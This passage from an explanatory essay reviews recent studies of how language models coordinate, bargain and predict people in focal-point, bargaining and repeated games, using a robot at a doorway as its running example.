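Large language models learn mostly from human text, so they might have absorbed human conventions that a self-play agent never encounters.

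Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from the 2010 experiments by Bardsley and co-authors in Amsterdam and Nottingham, but recruited no new human participants. Their main results come from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 with 70 to 72 billion parameters, and from OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, all openly available models from 2024 and 2025. The paper also includes some results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

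The researchers measured agreement by multiplying the chance that two random players choose the same option by the number of options. Random choice scores 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. People trying to coordinate scored 1.85 on average in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. On a question with five options, those scores correspond to matching 37% and 44% of the time. A mixed group of models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The paper is inconsistent about how models from a single family compare with people in Nottingham. According to the text, people were still ahead when trying to coordinate, but in the table the Llama models are ahead, at 2.50.

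However, this index can mislead anybody who wants a model to coordinate with people, because it only measures agreement *within* a group. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match a partner chose Florida. When a prompt encouraged models to pick the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, almost every time in some versions of the task. The models' index when trying to coordinate was 2.86 and people's was 2.88, so by that measure the two groups are about equally good at coordinating, but a typical person and a typical model would have chosen different answers.

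Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People overwhelmingly chose money. Without a hint, the models most often chose chocolate, and the hint about unlike options moved them to "win nothing". This increased their agreement with each other from 2.71 to 3.25, but hardly anyone would expect a person to choose that option.

The most useful test for a robot is therefore one in which Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. This is how the index changed when the answers came from the pool instead of from people alone:

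| Prompt | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose an option unlike the others | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Use the four focal properties | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Think like a person from that city | −0.09 | −0.49 |

Adding the model almost always reduced agreement. The size of the drop gives a rough estimate of how often a person and the model would match. If the pool is half people and half model, a random pair is two people a quarter of the time, two copies of the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. In Nottingham without a hint, the pool's index was 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Pairs of people contribute 2.18 ÷ 4, or about 0.55. The model's index with itself can't be much below 1, so pairs of copies contribute at least about 0.25. That leaves at most about 0.51 for the mixed pairs, and because they are half of all pairs, their index is at most about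 1.03. So a person and the model would have matched about as often as if one of them had chosen at random, or less often.

According to the abstract, simple prompts substantially improve coordination between people and models. Asking the model to think like a local reduced the harm, but the pool still did worse than people alone. That prompt also told the model that its partner was a person from the city, whereas the standard prompt told it that its partner was another language model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing who the partner is, information a robot would have.

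Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers shuffled the list each time. When choosing among the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the prompt about Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year. People were more likely to choose 2000.

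### Language models and conflicting interests

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players, blue and orange, each decide who should get every disc on a board. If they agree about a disc, its value goes to the player they both chose. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With five discs, the game has 32 pure equilibria, one for each way of dividing them up.

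The orange player's choices below come from an earlier experiment with students by Mizrahi and co-authors (2020), who also built the rule-based and trained strategies. The table gives total points:

| Blue player | Blue's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
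| Program trained on people's choices | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Language model (GPT-oss) | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Both sides scored higher when the language model played blue than when a human did, and higher still with the one-line rule about distance. Aharon and colleagues describe the model as similar to a cooperative player. Model size mainly affected the partner's score. With the standard prompt, the person averaged 18.8 points with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B, while both models averaged about 28.5.

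The strategy of claiming everything earned the most for the player using it because disagreeing over a disc loses only a fifth of the disc's value. Let *p* be the chance that the other player leaves a disc to you. Claiming it is worth *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) times its value, and leaving it is worth −0.2*p* times its value, so you should claim it whenever *p* is above 1/7. At the doorway, the robot should go only if the person is at least 80% likely to leave the door to it, so a program that learned to claim everything at the Bargaining Table would be dangerous there.

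The students also couldn't respond to any of these strategies, because the researchers matched each one with choices the students had already made. Somebody who met the greedy player repeatedly would probably stop giving it anything.

### Can a language model predict a stranger?

A robot could use a language model to predict what a person is likely to do, then choose its own best response. The largest test of such predictions, in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), used 1,500 games drawn at random from a family of 883,320. In each game, two players each choose a whole number within some range and earn points for their own choice, plus a bonus that depends on both choices. Most of these games have several symmetric equilibria, and one has 10,051.

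Manning and Horton used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They wrote prompts that describe different depths of strategic reasoning and weighted them to match fewer than 200 human choices in one earlier game. They then used the resulting mixture of simulated players to predict how people would play the new games, which 4,249 people played once each. For comparison, the researchers computed the equilibrium that a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects.

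On average, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that the selected equilibrium did, and they predicted better in 62% of the games. The ratio was 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy model and 1.54 against GPT-4o without special prompts.

The simulated players had a smaller advantage over a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely. They gave people's choices only 1.22 times the probability that the uniform guess did. The uniform guess therefore beat the Harsanyi–Selten choice by a factor of about 1.13 (1.38 divided by 1.22) and unprompted GPT-4o by about 1.26. The measure heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, even though Manning and Horton allowed for 20% random play in each of these models. Still, the result counts against using either the equilibrium theory or unprompted GPT-4o to predict a stranger's first move.

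The tuned players predicted people's choices often enough to be useful. The number they rated most likely matched the person's choice 24% of the time, and one of their top three matched it 53% of the time. But at the doorway, predictions of this quality would rarely make the robot 80% sure that the person will wait. The study also only partly tests equilibrium selection, because 467 of the 1,487 games with a computed equilibrium have only one symmetric equilibrium. Newer models may well predict better than GPT-4o.

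### Different models, different habits

A person who has learned how one model behaves may be wrong about the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. The models played against each other and fixed strategies, such as copying the partner's last move.

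The models' overall coordination rates were between 0.62 and 0.85. Affonso considers this a narrow range, but the difference would matter a good deal at the door. If half of the failures were collisions and half were standoffs, a pair that coordinated 85% of the time would average about 1.4 each, and a pair that coordinated 62% of the time would average −0.35. We also can't tell from an overall rate *which* equilibrium the players reach, or whether a person would expect the same one.

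Cooperation varied far more. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, and the developer predicted a model's rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Rates also changed between generations, in opposite directions:

| Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Two models can even behave similarly for most of a game and differently at the end. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

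A convention depends on stable expectations, so these changes are a problem for any robot whose behaviour comes from a language model. A software update could change its play overnight, while the people at the door still expect what they learned last week. Affonso didn't test people, but they might react like the participants in the merger experiment, who blamed each other for a clash between two sets of habits.

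### Can reasoning agents learn an equilibrium as they play?

A model that doesn't start with the right convention might still find one through repeated play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a result of this kind, extending the 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that also supports learning from a list of partner types.

Kang's agents also keep a probability for each strategy on a list, but they pick one strategy at random according to these probabilities and play the best response to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because the models' output is partly random.

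This is a third way to turn a belief into an action, and it gives a lower average payoff than the best action while the belief is still uncertain. With a 70% belief that the person expects the robot to go first, the robot would go 70% of the time. Its average payoff would be 0.7 × (−0.9) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.45. That is better than the −0.9 from always going, which is the choice under the most-probable-equilibrium rule, but well below the 0.6 from always waiting. The difference disappears as the belief approaches certainty, which is the long-run case the theorem covers.

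It says that play in an endlessly repeated game will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, under three main assumptions:

- Each agent's finite list of strategies includes the one its partner is really following.
- What happens in the game eventually rules out every listed strategy that would call for a different response.
- The game isn't of a certain adversarial kind, such as rock-paper-scissors.

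The doorway game meets the third condition because a robot that leads gets 3, more than the 0.4 that the person could limit it to. Listing a stranger's true strategy is much harder, as it was with the handwritten lists of partner types.

The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium the players will approach, and how soon. In the repeated doorway game, it is an equilibrium for the robot to go first every day, for the person to go first every day, or for the two to take turns. A robot could therefore satisfy the theorem by colliding with a person for a month and then settling into the equilibrium that the person likes least.

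Kang tested the idea with two copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games, including a battle of the sexes. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and the results are for rounds 190 to 200. With known payoffs, the copies almost always reached an equilibrium, even without the special procedure, and in the battle of the sexes they did so in every run.

In a second test, the prompt described one cooperative pattern and told each copy to expect its partner to follow it. With Kang's procedure, the copies followed the pattern at least 99.5% of the time in all five games. Without it, they never did, even when the prompt asked them to predict the partner's next move first. When the copies had to learn their own payoffs from noisy feedback, the rate with the procedure fell to between 73% and 79%.

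The model's own reasoning is only part of the procedure. The model picks a label for its partner's strategy from a short menu, and the agent then simulates the outcomes of various responses and chooses the best. More importantly, the prompt had already solved the selection problem by naming the equilibrium, as Kang acknowledges. The two players were also copies with the same prompt and menu, so they had far more in common than strangers would, and a human partner would have seen neither the prompt nor the menu.
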